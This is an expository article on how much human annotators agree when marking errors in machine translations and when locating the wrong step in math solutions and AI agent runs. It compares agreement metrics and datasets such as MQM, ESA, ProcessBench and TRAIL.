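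- **Counts:** ignore location and compare how many minor and how many major errors each annotator marked in each text. Krippendorff's alpha with an interval distance suits this.

In the running example, only the annotators' first spans can be paired. Their boundaries nearly agree (an intersection over union of 0.75), but their severities differ. A marked one major and one minor error and B marked two minor ones, so their counts differ by one for each severity. Boundary and severity agreement leave out the two unpaired spans, so a paper that reports these measures should also report how many spans were paired.

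In *On reporting scores and agreement for error annotation tasks*, Popović and Belz compared raw error counts, errors as a percentage of all words, and each error type as a percentage of all errors. They recommend raw counts for measuring agreement.

Two groups of annotators can rate the same percentage of their errors major even when one group marks far more errors, so comparing percentages alone can mislead. For *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ESA, MQM annotators marked English–German translations from WMT23 that another group had already marked for WMT. The WMT group marked 3.37 errors per segment (a sentence or paragraph that annotators judge as one unit), about six times the new group's 0.53. Both groups rated 67% of their errors minor and 33% major.

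### What the Apple study found

In October 2026, Almaghout and colleagues at Apple published a comparison of human agreement on three sets of translations:

- **WMT23, marked with MQM:** English–German and Chinese–English, with 190 and 179 segments translated by 13 and 16 systems. The segments average 144 English words or 264 Chinese characters, and three rounds of annotators marked each one.
- **Web texts, marked with MQM:** 70 language pairs, with 50 to 200 segments each. The segments are several paragraphs long, and people and various systems translated them. A vendor's annotators marked them in two rounds. Apple has not released this set.
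- **WMT25, marked with ESA:** 14 language pairs across five domains, including news, social media and literature.

The study treats each round as one annotator, although several people worked on each. The table gives the F1 between rounds. Span overlap is any-overlap F1, and in the rows for major and minor errors, spans must also have the same severity to match.

| | WMT23 (MQM) | 70 language pairs (MQM) | WMT25 (ESA) |
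|---|---|---|---|
| Span overlap | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Character overlap | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Error-free segments | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

Boundary differences explain only a small part of the disagreement. On WMT23, the span overlap score is 0.49 below perfect, even though any shared character counts as a match. Scoring by character lowers it by another 0.08. This comparison is rough, because character scores give long spans more weight, but the other two sets show the same pattern. Most disagreements occur where one annotator marked an error and the other marked nothing.

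The table also allows a rough estimate of severity agreement. If overlapping errors count as matches only when their severity is the same, the F1 over all errors must lie between the F1 for major errors and the F1 for minor errors, so between 0.33 and 0.45 on WMT23. Dividing by the span overlap of 0.51 implies that annotators gave 65–88% of their overlapping errors the same severity. The range is 56–75% for the 70 language pairs and 51–71% for the ESA data. Two annotators who each rated a third of their errors major at random would agree on 56%, so severity agreement is clearly better than chance only on WMT23.

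On WMT23 and WMT25, annotators agree more on major errors than on minor ones, as expected, since major errors change the meaning. On the 70 language pairs, they agree less on major errors (0.20) than on minor ones (0.27), possibly because the vendor's annotators worked in many different languages and had less of a shared idea of what "major" means.

Requiring annotators to choose the same category lowers agreement further, especially for rare categories. On WMT23, F1 was 0.37 for mistranslations and 0.36 for omissions, but only 0.19 for awkward style and 0.18 for grammar. Most rare categories were close to zero, with 0.04 for the format of names and of currencies, 0.01 for inconsistent terminology, and 0.00 for register (such as an informal pronoun in a formal letter). Garbled characters were an exception at 0.28, probably because they need no interpretation. Classifying the same error differently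 also lowers the score more for a rare category. If one annotator labels a wrongly written name "name format" and another labels it "mistranslation", the score for mistranslations barely changes, but the score for name formats can halve.

Agreement on totals was no better. On WMT23, alpha was well below 0.667 for the MQM scores and for the numbers of major and minor errors. Among the 70 language pairs, alpha for the scores rarely reached that level, with Russian to English and Chinese to English among the exceptions. Pairs without English had the lowest average, and agreement for English to Hindi and English to Thai was negative or close to zero. Almaghout and colleagues suspect problems in one of the two rounds for those languages. They also question whether 0.667 is a realistic target for such a subjective task. That is a fair point, but a value near zero would be poor even against a lower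 target.

The very high alpha for English to Egyptian Arabic scores in the ESA data is also misleading. It was above 0.90 in every domain. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and the instructions tell annotators to give 0 to any translation in the wrong variety. The annotators agreed on which translations those were, and the large distance between 0 and an ordinary score made alpha high. Suppose two annotators both give 0 to the same 60% of translations and choose their scores for the others independently, averaging 85 with a standard deviation of 10. Their alpha would be about 0.98, even though they would agree only by chance on which of the remaining translations are better.

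### Why is "no error" so hard to agree on?

Almaghout and colleagues attribute the low agreement on error-free segments to the length of their texts. A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a good translation contains one debatable phrase, and each annotator independently has a 25% chance of marking it. Each annotator then leaves 75% of such translations unmarked, and both leave the same translation unmarked in 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of cases. F1 for "no error" is 0.56 / 0.75 = 0.75. With eight debatable phrases, each annotator leaves only 0.75⁸ = 10% of the translations unmarked, and F1 falls to 0.10, even though the annotators are as likely to mark each phrase as before.

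In this calculation, F1 always equals the share of texts that each annotator leaves unmarked, so a high value may only mean that annotators mark little. This is a reason for caution about the F1 of 0.47 in the ESA data. The two groups of ESA annotators hired by Kocmi and colleagues marked 0.45 and 1.00 errors per segment, while the WMT group that used MQM marked 3.37. If ESA annotators leave about half of all segments unmarked, an F1 of 0.47 would be no better than chance.

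Annotators agree more on single sentences. In *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena, 2018), two annotators marked errors in three systems' Croatian translations of 100 English sentences. Kappa for whether a sentence contained any error was 0.64, although they occasionally discussed difficult sentences, which probably raised agreement. Kappa was 0.80 for the weakest system and 0.51 for the best. Klubička and colleagues suggest that the best system's errors were more debatable.

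### Where does an error start and end?

*Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation*, by Lommel, Popović and Burchardt, gives examples of annotators disagreeing about where an error begins and ends. Three to five professional translators per language pair were asked to mark the shortest span that contained each error. One Spanish translation had "había sido a Eton" (had been to Eton) instead of "había ido" (had gone). One annotator marked only the wrong word, "sido", and another marked the whole verb, "había sido". In the same sentence, the words for "first-year PPE student" were in the wrong order. One annotator included "de PPE" in the error and another did not, because the phrase has two correct orders and only one requires moving "de PPE".

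Word-by-word agreement can be misleading in such cases. Three annotators marked that sentence. Two of them found the same two errors but marked different boundaries, and their kappa was 0.53. The third annotator also marked another wrong word, "Es". Her kappa with one of the other two was 0.89, although that annotator had missed this error. As with character-level agreement, a longer mismatch lowers agreement more, even when the annotators disagree only about boundaries.

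Lommel and colleagues separated the two problems by category. The table gives the percentage of cases in which pairs of annotators disagreed for German–English translations.

| | Whether the sentence contains this type of error | Exact span of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Word order | 8.9% | 24.2% |
| Mistranslation | 27.1% | 4.4% |
| Terminology | 19.1% | 8.9% |

Annotators mostly agreed that a sentence had a word-order problem but often disagreed about which words were out of place. When both marked a mistranslation, they rarely disagreed about its span. Better instructions on boundaries would therefore mainly help with word order. For mistranslations, a team would gain more from agreeing on what counts as one. The rates of span disagreement may be slightly too high, since they include cases where two annotators marked unrelated errors of the same type.

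Lommel and colleagues found an average word-level kappa of only 0.30 across four language directions. Klubička and colleagues avoided boundary disputes by comparing which types of error each annotator had found in a sentence, and got a kappa of 0.51. Part of the difference is due to the studies using different translations and annotators. The sentence-level method also counts two annotators as agreeing even when they mark different mistranslations in the same sentence.

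### Severity when the spans overlap

Kocmi and colleagues compared the errors marked by their MQM annotators with those marked by the WMT group. The errors overlapped in 50.2% of cases, overlapped with the same severity in 23.7%, and overlapped with the same severity and category in 10.0%. Severity therefore matched in 23.7 / 50.2 = 47% of the overlaps. Since both groups rated 67% of their errors minor, this is below the 0.67² + 0.33² = 56% expected if severities were assigned at random.

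Kocmi and colleagues also had the same annotators mark the same documents again two months later. The new marks overlapped with the old ones in only 29.3% of cases, and severity matched in 58% of those overlaps, again close to chance. This overlap was lower than the overlap between the two groups because the WMT group had marked so much text that almost any error was likely to touch one of its spans.

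These figures are worse than the 65–88% that the Apple study implies for WMT23. The Apple study compared WMT annotators who used the same tool and had the same professional background, whereas Kocmi and colleagues compared groups that had used different interfaces and seen the translations in a different order. Severity seems to be partly a convention shared within a group of annotators, so labels from two vendors may not mean the same thing even if both followed the same written definitions.

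### Agreement on WMT20 and WMT21

In *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024) calculated agreement for two earlier sets of English–German annotations and compared it with agreement on their own annotations of eight translation tasks.

| | Kappa by segment | Alpha by span |
|---|---|---|
| WMT20, English–German | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| WMT21, English–German | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Eight tasks, average | 0.35 | 0.57 |

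Yan and colleagues report averages of 0.321 and 0.555, which include the two WMT rows. The averages in the table cover only their own eight tasks, so they show a somewhat larger improvement than the paper claims. Alpha ranged from 0.44 for Chinese-to-English news to 0.88 for Russian-to-English, where kappa was only 0.34.

They credit their higher agreement to a two-round process. Two experts first practised on ten groups of translations, discussed their disagreements and revised their marks, then worked alone on the rest. Two other experts then approved or changed those annotations. If the published values describe the annotations after this review, they are not comparable with the WMT values, because people who edit existing marks will agree more than people who start from a blank text. The practice could also have raised agreement, but the figures don't separate its effect from that of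 the editing.

Agreement on the WMT20 annotations again varies with the measure. For English–German, *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) quotes a pairwise agreement of 0.584 from Freitag and colleagues, compared with the 0.21 and 0.46 in the table. For Chinese–English, it quotes 0.412.

### How one severity dispute changes a score

MQM scores a translation by adding the weights of all marked errors, so a higher score means a worse translation. Freitag and colleagues fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major one. They chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of translation systems with the ability to tell them apart.

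In the running example, A's marks give a score of 5 + 1 = 6, and B's give 1 + 1 = 2. The scores differ only because A rated the error at the start of the answer major and B rated it minor. If B had also rated it major, both scores would be 6, even though the annotators' other marks are in different places.

| Weight of a major error | A's score | B's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
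| 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 2 | 9 |

If a major error has a weight of 5 and a minor error a weight of 1, a disagreement over whether one error is major or minor changes the score as much as missing four minor errors. Giving major errors a weight of 1 would remove this problem, but then a reversed meaning would count no more than a clumsy phrase.

The 4-point gap between a major and a minor error is large compared with the differences between systems. In the English–German data of Freitag and colleagues, the best machine translation system averaged 2.02 points per segment and the worst 2.99. If, in one of every four segments, one annotator rated an error major and another rated it minor, the first annotator's average would be one point higher, slightly more than the difference between the best and worst systems. The six annotators' actual averages ranged from 1.69 to 2.45 for English–German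 and from 3.50 to 6.27 for Chinese–English, though each annotator rated about the same amount of output from each system.

Such differences mostly cancel out when the same people judge every system, which is how Freitag and colleagues assigned the documents. The group that marked WMT23 translations for WMT gave an average score of 7.1, and the group that marked them for Kocmi and colleagues gave 1.2, so a score from one group can't be meaningfully compared with a score from the other. The two groups still agreed on which system was better for 94.9% of system pairs.

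The cancelling works much less well for single translations. Suppose one translation has a single disputed error and another has three minor ones. If the disputed error is major, the scores are 5 and 3, and the second translation is better. If it is minor, the scores are 1 and 3, and the first is better. Riley and colleagues found that two professional annotators gave the same verdict (better, worse or equal) on two translations of the same WMT23 news segment in 53–58% of cases. Many reward models learn from rankings of individual outputs, so this figure matters more for training.

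Two exceptions in the weighting can produce even larger gaps. A minor punctuation error counts 0.1, but one that changes the meaning, such as the missing comma in "Let's eat grandma", counts 5. If two annotators disagree about whether a comma changes the meaning, one can therefore give the error fifty times the weight the other does. Annotators can also label a whole segment a "non-translation", which counts 25, if it is too garbled for them to separate the errors. If one annotator does so and another marks a single major error, their scores differ by 20. Agreement on this label is poor, with an F1 of 0.17 on WMT23 and 0.05 on the 70 language pairs in the Apple study.

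ESA avoids MQM's weights because annotators choose the overall score themselves, from 0 to 100. In the study by Kocmi and colleagues, one ESA group marked more than twice as many errors as the other (1.00 per segment against 0.45). Under MQM weights, its penalty would have been twice as large (2.2 points against 1.1), but the group that marked more errors actually gave a slightly higher overall score (84.5 against 81.8). ESA scores are still unreliable by the usual standard, since their alpha in the Apple study was below 0.667 for nearly all language pairs and domains.

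### Do exact boundaries matter?

Freitag and colleagues ignore a span's length and position when they calculate a score, arguing that the span adds little information once the severity and category are known. This is reasonable for ranking translation systems. Whether an annotator marks "sido" or "había sido", the correction and penalty are the same, so the choice doesn't affect the comparison between systems.

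The argument fails when boundaries change the number of errors, as in the split-error case. The guidelines tell annotators to record two mistranslated words in a sentence as two errors, so a phrase that one annotator marks as a single major error (5 points) may count 15 points if another marks three words in it separately. Kocmi and colleagues give a German example in which a system chose the wrong verb for "entered", and the annotator marked the mistake twice because it affected two words in different parts of the verb phrase. Longer texts make this worse, because MQM adds up errors without adjusting for length. Freitag and colleagues limited the effect by allowing at most five errors per segment, but with this cap a segment with five major errors gets the same score as one with nine.

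Annotators can also give equal scores while disagreeing about the errors, as would happen if B had rated the first error major. This may not matter to someone who only wants a score for the answer, but someone correcting the answer would miss one of the errors by relying on either annotator alone.

Position and length matter most when a model learns from the marked words. Riley and colleagues make this point about metrics that predict error spans, which developers can improve only if the human spans they test against are good. A developer who penalizes each marked word would penalize "había", which is correct, when using one translator's annotations but not the other's. Under the ESA guidelines, annotators highlight the word or general area of an error, and the highlight doesn't have to be exact. This saves time without harming the scores, but it makes ESA spans a poor source of word-level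 penalties unless someone tightens the boundaries first.

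## How well do annotators agree on which step went wrong?

Step labels avoid most of the disagreements translators have about where an error starts and ends. If two annotators both mark step 4 of a solution as wrong, they have marked the same text, even if one objects to a minus sign and the other to the whole line. Ordinary kappa or alpha can therefore measure their agreement, but someone still has to divide the solution into steps, and how they divide it affects how often annotators agree.

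### Where does a step end?

In written mathematics, a line break usually separates one step from the next. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a model to write one step per line, then had people judge its solutions to competition problems. This produced PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, generated each step separately by stopping the model at every new line. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, covers mechanical tasks such as sorting words alphabetically.

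*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) could not rely on line breaks to separate steps, because its solutions came from twelve models that used them differently. Some models started a new line after every fragment, while others put several pieces of reasoning in one paragraph. The researchers removed all the line breaks and had the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones between logically complete steps. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the researchers dropped those whose final answer changed. *AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also used a model to divide reasoning about sound recordings, with instructions to aim for 5 to 12 steps and avoid steps shorter than about 80 characters.

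Whether a near miss counts as a disagreement depends on how long the steps are. Suppose one annotator traces a mistake to line 6 of a twelve-line solution and another traces it to line 7. If each line is a step, they disagree. If each step has four lines, both lines are in step 2 and the annotators agree. Longer steps therefore raise agreement even if the annotators read no more carefully. They also make it more likely that two annotators mark the same step for different reasons.

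An agent's run is harder to divide because a single model response may contain reasoning and several tool calls, each of which returns a result. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) write in *Annotrace* that text annotation tools don't represent steps or tool calls, so annotators are unsure what the smallest unit is. Their tool converts logs from six formats into an ordered, nested list of steps.

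*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) gives an example from *TRAIL* (2025), a dataset of errors in agent runs. The agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. The error label is on the failed tool call in steps 4 and 5, but on the model output that produced the bad arguments in steps 6 and 7. If one annotator always labeled the tool call and another always labeled the model output, they would disagree about the location of every error, even though they understood the problem in the same way.

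### Why do many datasets keep only the first error?

After the first mistake in a solution, it is unclear what counts as a correct step. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a step calculates x = 2 when x should be 3, and the next steps apply valid algebra to the wrong value. Because those later steps could be called either correct or incorrect, Zheng and colleagues record only the earliest error. Tyen and colleagues had their annotators skip the remaining steps for the same reason. Lightman and colleagues also stopped at the first mistake, partly to limit the labeling work, since without an answer that is easy to check, deciding whether a solution is correct takes about as much work as finding its first mistake.

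Researchers have published different rules for labelling the steps that follow an error. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts label all 1,860 steps of 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems, counting any step that builds on an earlier mistake as wrong, as in competition marking. Zhao and colleagues call a later step wrong if it uses the earlier error to advance the reasoning, but not if it merely restates that error. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) study agents that search for documents before answering, and keep labelling after an error because an agent can recover from a failed search by trying a better query.

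The *Hard2Verify* rule affects agreement as well as the labels. Suppose annotator A finds an error in step 3 of a ten-step solution, and annotator B finds one only in step 8. If every later step builds on the mistake, the rule makes steps 3–10 wrong for A and steps 8–10 wrong for B, so they disagree on five steps. If they judged each step on its own, they would disagree only on steps 3 and 8.

First-error labels need no such rule, but they can hide agreement. Annotator A may mark step 3 and annotator B step 8, even though both would object to step 8. They differ because A is stricter about step 3, but since the data don't record A's objection to step 8, they appear to disagree about where the error is.

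### How far apart are two first-error labels?

Exact agreement is the share of solutions for which two annotators name the same step, or both say there is no error. Like plain kappa, it gives no credit when the annotators name neighbouring steps. Measures with a tolerance count two labels as a match if they are within a set number of steps of each other. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines such a score for programs that locate the step where an agent's run went wrong, and it works equally well for comparing two annotators.

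A tolerance also makes it easier to agree by chance. The table shows how often two people would match if each picked a step at random.

| Number of steps | Same step | Within one step | Within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 52% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 80% |
| 22 | 5% | 13% | 44% |
| 156 | 0.6% | 2% | 7% |

The flawed ProcessBench solutions average between 5 and 9 steps, depending on the problem source, so even a tolerance of one step is generous. Actual chance agreement is probably higher than in the table, because first errors cluster near the beginning of a solution. In the easier half of ProcessBench, many occur in the first four steps.

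Krippendorff's alpha with an interval distance would give partial credit without a cut-off, but "no error" has no position on the scale. ProcessBench stores "no error" as −1 and numbers the steps from 0, so an interval alpha computed directly on these labels would treat "no error" and "error in the first step" as nearly the same judgment. This is another reason to measure agreement on presence and position separately, and to compare positions only where both annotators found an error.

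Another option is to compare the labels step by step. An annotator who puts the first error at step 6 has labelled steps 1–5 correct and step 6 incorrect, and has left the later steps unlabelled. If a second annotator chooses step 7 or step 15, the two agree on five of the six steps that both labelled, or 83%. Two annotators who choose steps 2 and 15 agree on one of two steps, or 50%. Whenever two annotators choose different steps, this method finds exactly one disagreement per solution, and the percentage depends on how many steps both marked correct before it.

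### From sorting words to olympiad problems

Annotators agree almost perfectly when the steps are mechanical. Tyen and colleagues had at least three people without special expertise check each of 300 traces per task:

| Task | Average steps | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 0.998 |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 0.996 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 5.0 | 0.984 |
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 0.979 |

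They chose these tasks partly because the mistakes were likely to be unambiguous. In one trace, the model sorts four words and leaves "hypochlorite" out of the order, an omission any careful reader can see. The agreement values show that people can label the first error consistently, but not that they would do so on harder material.

Even here, high agreement doesn't guarantee that the labels are complete. Of the 300 arithmetic traces, 255 have a wrong final answer, but only 238 are labeled as containing a mistake, so the annotators found no mistake in at least 17 traces with a wrong answer. Some of these answers may have been marked wrong only because of their format, since Tyen and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer.

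Agreement is much lower on difficult mathematics. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise, who had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial. They still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three people labelled each solution, and if they disagreed, a fourth and, if needed, a fifth joined until three had given the same label. The problems came from four collections, ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad mathematics (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH).

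| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions settled by the first three | 66.7% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| Flawed solutions settled by a fourth | 21.3% | 24.4% | 24.1% | 25.6% |
| Flawed solutions settled by a fifth | 12.1% | 16.2% | 23.1% | 26.6% |
| Correct solutions settled by the first three | 95.9% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 80.1% |

The annotators agreed much more often that a solution was correct than on where a flawed one went wrong, partly because a flawed solution offers several steps to choose from. On hard problems, a correct final answer did not reliably mean that the steps were correct. Among the Omni-MATH solutions with a correct final answer, 51.8% contained an error, compared with 3.5% for GSM8K.

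These percentages leave out the roughly 30% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded, almost all because no three annotators agreed on them. Across the four collections, the first three annotators agreed on 66% of the remaining solutions, or about 46% of all solutions. Most of the discarded solutions were probably flawed, since annotators disagreed mainly on flawed ones. If all of them were, the first three annotators agreed on the location of the error in about a third of all flawed solutions, compared with 54% of the retained ones.

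Disagreement was also concentrated in certain solutions. The fifth annotator settled slightly more of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions than the fourth, but would have settled about a third as many if all of them had been equally hard. Some solutions therefore have an error that almost everyone finds, while experts disagree about others however many are asked, and an average agreement rate doesn't show this difference.

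### Agreement with a reference or a reviewer

Lightman and colleagues controlled the quality of PRM800K by comparing labellers with the researchers. Before the main phase, each labeller answered 30 control questions for which researchers had marked the steps that could reasonably be called incorrect. Labellers had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time to be admitted. Lightman and colleagues included 10 to 20 more control problems in each of the ten later rounds, and used them to remove labellers whose work got worse and to explain common mistakes.

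A score against reference labels measures accuracy, not agreement between labellers. Two people who each match the reference on 75% of questions could agree with each other on as few as 50%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on about 56% of questions, and they might also agree on a few wrong labels. The entrance test was also so short that someone who matches the researchers 65% of the time would pass about once in eight attempts, if each question is scored only as right or wrong.

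The control questions also reveal little about PRM800K's third label, "neutral", because they test whether labellers recognize incorrect steps. Lightman and colleagues describe this label in two ways. In the main text, a neutral step is ambiguous, for example because it is subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor suggestion. In the labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, but doesn't progress towards the solution. A misleading step would be neutral under the first description and probably negative under the second. A step that only restates the problem would be neutral under the second, but it isn't ambiguous. Anyone reporting agreement on PRM800K should therefore say whether they treat neutral as a separate label or merge it with positive.

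For *Hard2Verify*, a project that took more than 500 hours, researchers spot-checked the experts' labels. The labels also went through three rounds of human review, which Pandit and colleagues describe as independent agreement checks. Review probably improved the labels, but, as with the translation annotations of Yan and colleagues, it doesn't show how often people labeling from scratch would agree.

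*AudioProcessBench* reports the highest recent agreement on step errors, but only for easy cases. Zhao and colleagues had two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, label every step, then sampled 200 traces from those on which the models agreed completely. Two members of the research team reviewed this sample independently and agreed on more than 95% of error positions. This supports using agreement between models to find traces that need little checking. It doesn't show how well people agree on the traces that divided the models, where human labels matter most.

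In the same 200 traces, reviewers who marked the same step didn't always find the same error. They agreed on the type of error in just over 85% of cases. The types included a sound that isn't in the recording, a misheard word and an invalid inference. When they disagreed, perhaps one reviewer thought the model had misheard the speaker, and the other thought it had heard correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion.

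### Which step made the agent fail?

For long agent runs, annotators often have to identify which step caused the failure, rather than which step is wrong. This is harder because a run may contain many mistakes, some of which the agent later repairs. Zhang, Yin and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. To apply this definition, annotators have to judge how the run would have gone if a mistake had been corrected.

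The definition leaves room for disagreement about that imagined run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues assume that the actions after the corrected step are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this assumption could make almost any early mistake decisive, because the agent would do everything right afterwards. If the agent instead keeps acting as it usually does, the same correction might not make the run succeed.

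Other projects ask for different steps. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest decisive error still unrepaired when the run ends. They note that another dataset marks the point where failure becomes inevitable. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators record both the root cause and the first step where the failure becomes visible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) marks the earliest deviation that led to the failure and compares it with the decisive steps of Zhang, Yin and colleagues. A deviation before the decisive step is consistent with both definitions, so only a deviation after it counts as a real disagreement.

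In an example from Zhang, Feng and colleagues, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as if they covered two nights. A later check corrected a separate mistake in the food budget but left the lodging total unchanged, and the plan failed. The reference label is step 73, where the agent recorded the first wrong price. An annotator who marked step 74, where the hotel it eventually chose appears, would be off by one, and one who blamed the later check would be much further away, even though all three choices explain how the wrong price reached the final plan.

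Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science labelled these runs, which average 156 steps. Two or more students labelled 294 of the runs, giving 310 pairs of labels:

| Distance between the two labels | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same step | 40.3% |
| 1–5 steps | 10.0% |
| 6–20 steps | 11.6% |
| More than 20 steps | 38.1% |

Counting labels within five steps of each other as agreement raises the rate by only ten points. Nearly two-thirds of the pairs that disagreed were more than 20 steps apart, so they probably had different explanations for the failure, rather than different opinions about where one mistake started. Agreement on which member of the agent team was responsible was higher, at 66.1%, but there are far fewer team members than steps to choose from. Always naming the most frequently blamed role for each type of task would match the final labels 40.3% of the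 time.

### Higher figures for other agent datasets

Several other projects report much better agreement on agent runs:

- *TrajAudit* (2026) has two annotators find the earliest decisive error in runs by coding agents.
- *CUADebug* (2026) concerns agents that operate a computer through its screen. Annotators start from the visible failure and trace it back to its cause.
- For *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts independently label every step of runs by agents that use tools.

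| Source | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues | Root-cause step | 40.3% exact |
| *CUADebug* | Root-cause step | 85.8% exact, before disagreements were settled |
| *TrajAudit* | Earliest decisive error | Kappa 0.78 |
| *AgentProcessBench* | Label for every step | 89.1%, kappa 0.767 |

*AgentProcessBench* measures a different task from the other three. Its experts judge each step in turn and don't have to choose the one that went wrong. Its percentage agreement and kappa together imply chance agreement of about 53%, compared with nearly zero for finding one step in a long run.

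Run length may explain part of the gap between the other three. The coding runs in *TrajAudit* average 52 steps, a third as many as the runs in LongRCA Bench, although the two datasets may not count steps the same way. Two people who work closely together are also likely to agree more than 22 students.

*TrajAudit* also tests the labels by having annotators write a corrected version of the marked step and resuming the agent from there. If the agent then succeeds, the marked step probably contributed to the failure. But correcting an early plan and correcting a later edit could each make the same run succeed. Two annotators can therefore mark different steps that both pass the test, so low agreement on root causes doesn't always mean that an annotator is wrong.

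Agreement figures for the best-known agent datasets are harder to use. Zhang, Yin and colleagues divided 184 failed runs among three experts, with one annotator per run in the first round. The experts marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain and settled those by discussion. The published disagreement rates come from votes on these uncertain cases, so they don't describe the whole dataset. *TRAIL* had four annotators, measured agreement on a separate set of 63 runs, and reports that it was high. The inconsistent labels for the page-scrolling tool show that annotators can still apply different rules within a single run.

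Some published values measure agreement on something easier than which step went wrong. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* reports kappa between 0.77 and 0.88 for whether the agent completed the task, not for the root-cause step. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) reports that two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of 180 labels for how agents had failed, but each reviewer only accepted or rejected existing labels. Because they accepted nearly all of them, kappa was only 0.53.

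### When the annotators are models

Many step labels now come from models, so some agreement figures involve no people. Huang and colleagues report 91% agreement and a kappa of 0.82 between two models that labelled the same agent runs. For *ReCast* (2026), three models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6) named the root-cause step in each of 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 51% of the runs, and two agreed on another 23%. People reviewed the remaining 26%. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so a unanimous vote isn't equivalent to three independent human judgments.

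Kim and colleagues show how much such agreement depends on the type of step. QwQ-32B labelled 109,664 steps as good or bad, and Claude Opus 4.7 labelled a sample of 500 again under the same written rules. Kappa between the two models was 0.61 overall:

| Type of step | Kappa between the two models |
|---|---|
| Final answer | 0.82 |
| Search | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 0.12 |

The labelling prompt includes the correct answer, which makes a final answer fairly easy to judge. A search is good if the query is specific and finds relevant documents, which leaves more room for opinion. Reasoning is good if it extracts useful information or identifies a gap in what the agent knows, and bad if it only repeats earlier text. Kim and colleagues say agreement on reasoning is low because deciding what counts as new and useful is subjective.

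Reasoning steps made up only 10% of the sample, or about 50 steps if each item was one step, so the 0.12 is imprecise. They are even rarer in the training data, at 0.5% of all steps, so Kim and colleagues consider QwQ-32B a trustworthy labeller for their purpose. That is reasonable for agents that mostly search and answer, but the overall kappa of 0.61 would mislead someone using the same method to label long chains of reasoning.

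In the only human check, members of the research team labelled 50 runs, and their labels matched QwQ-32B's on 84% of steps. QwQ-32B labelled 64% of all steps good. If the team used that label at the same rate, chance agreement would be about 54% and kappa about 0.65, close to the kappa between the two models. The check didn't measure how often two team members would agree with each other. That matters most for the reasoning steps, where the two models agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

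## Why do annotators disagree, and what reduces it?

Two annotators may mark different errors in the same answer because one of them missed something, because the instructions don't cover the case, because one lacks the knowledge to judge it, or because the text supports both judgments. All four lower agreement, but they need different remedies. For example, clearer instructions don't help an annotator who reads too fast, and rereading doesn't settle a question with two defensible answers.

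To find the cause, researchers can have annotators mark the same text again later, have one annotator review another's marks, or ask for written reasons. Each cause should leave a different pattern:

| Cause | The same annotator marks the text again | Someone else reviews the mark | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed error | Her marks change | The reviewer accepts it | One annotator gives a reason that the other accepts |
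| Unclear rule | Her marks stay the same | The reviewer rejects it or changes its severity | The reasons rest on different readings of the instructions |
| Lack of expertise | She repeats her mistakes, or guesses | An expert rejects it | The reason contains a factual mistake |
| Real ambiguity | Her marks may change | Reviewers split, however many there are | Both reasons are sound |

In practice the patterns overlap, because an annotator who changes her mind about a borderline phrase looks the same as one who missed it the first time.

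### Marking the same text twice

Annotators also disagree with their own earlier marks, which different training can't explain. The translators in the ESA study reproduced few of their own MQM marks after two months, and their scores changed too. Kocmi and colleagues report a rank correlation (1 if two sets of scores put the translations in the same order, 0 if they are unrelated) of 0.15 between annotators' ESA scores and their own later scores, compared with 0.25 between two different groups of ESA annotators. Stable personal standards therefore explain little of the disagreement in ESA scores. For MQM, annotators agreed with themselves more than with the other group (0.21 against 0.12), but the two MQM groups used different tools.

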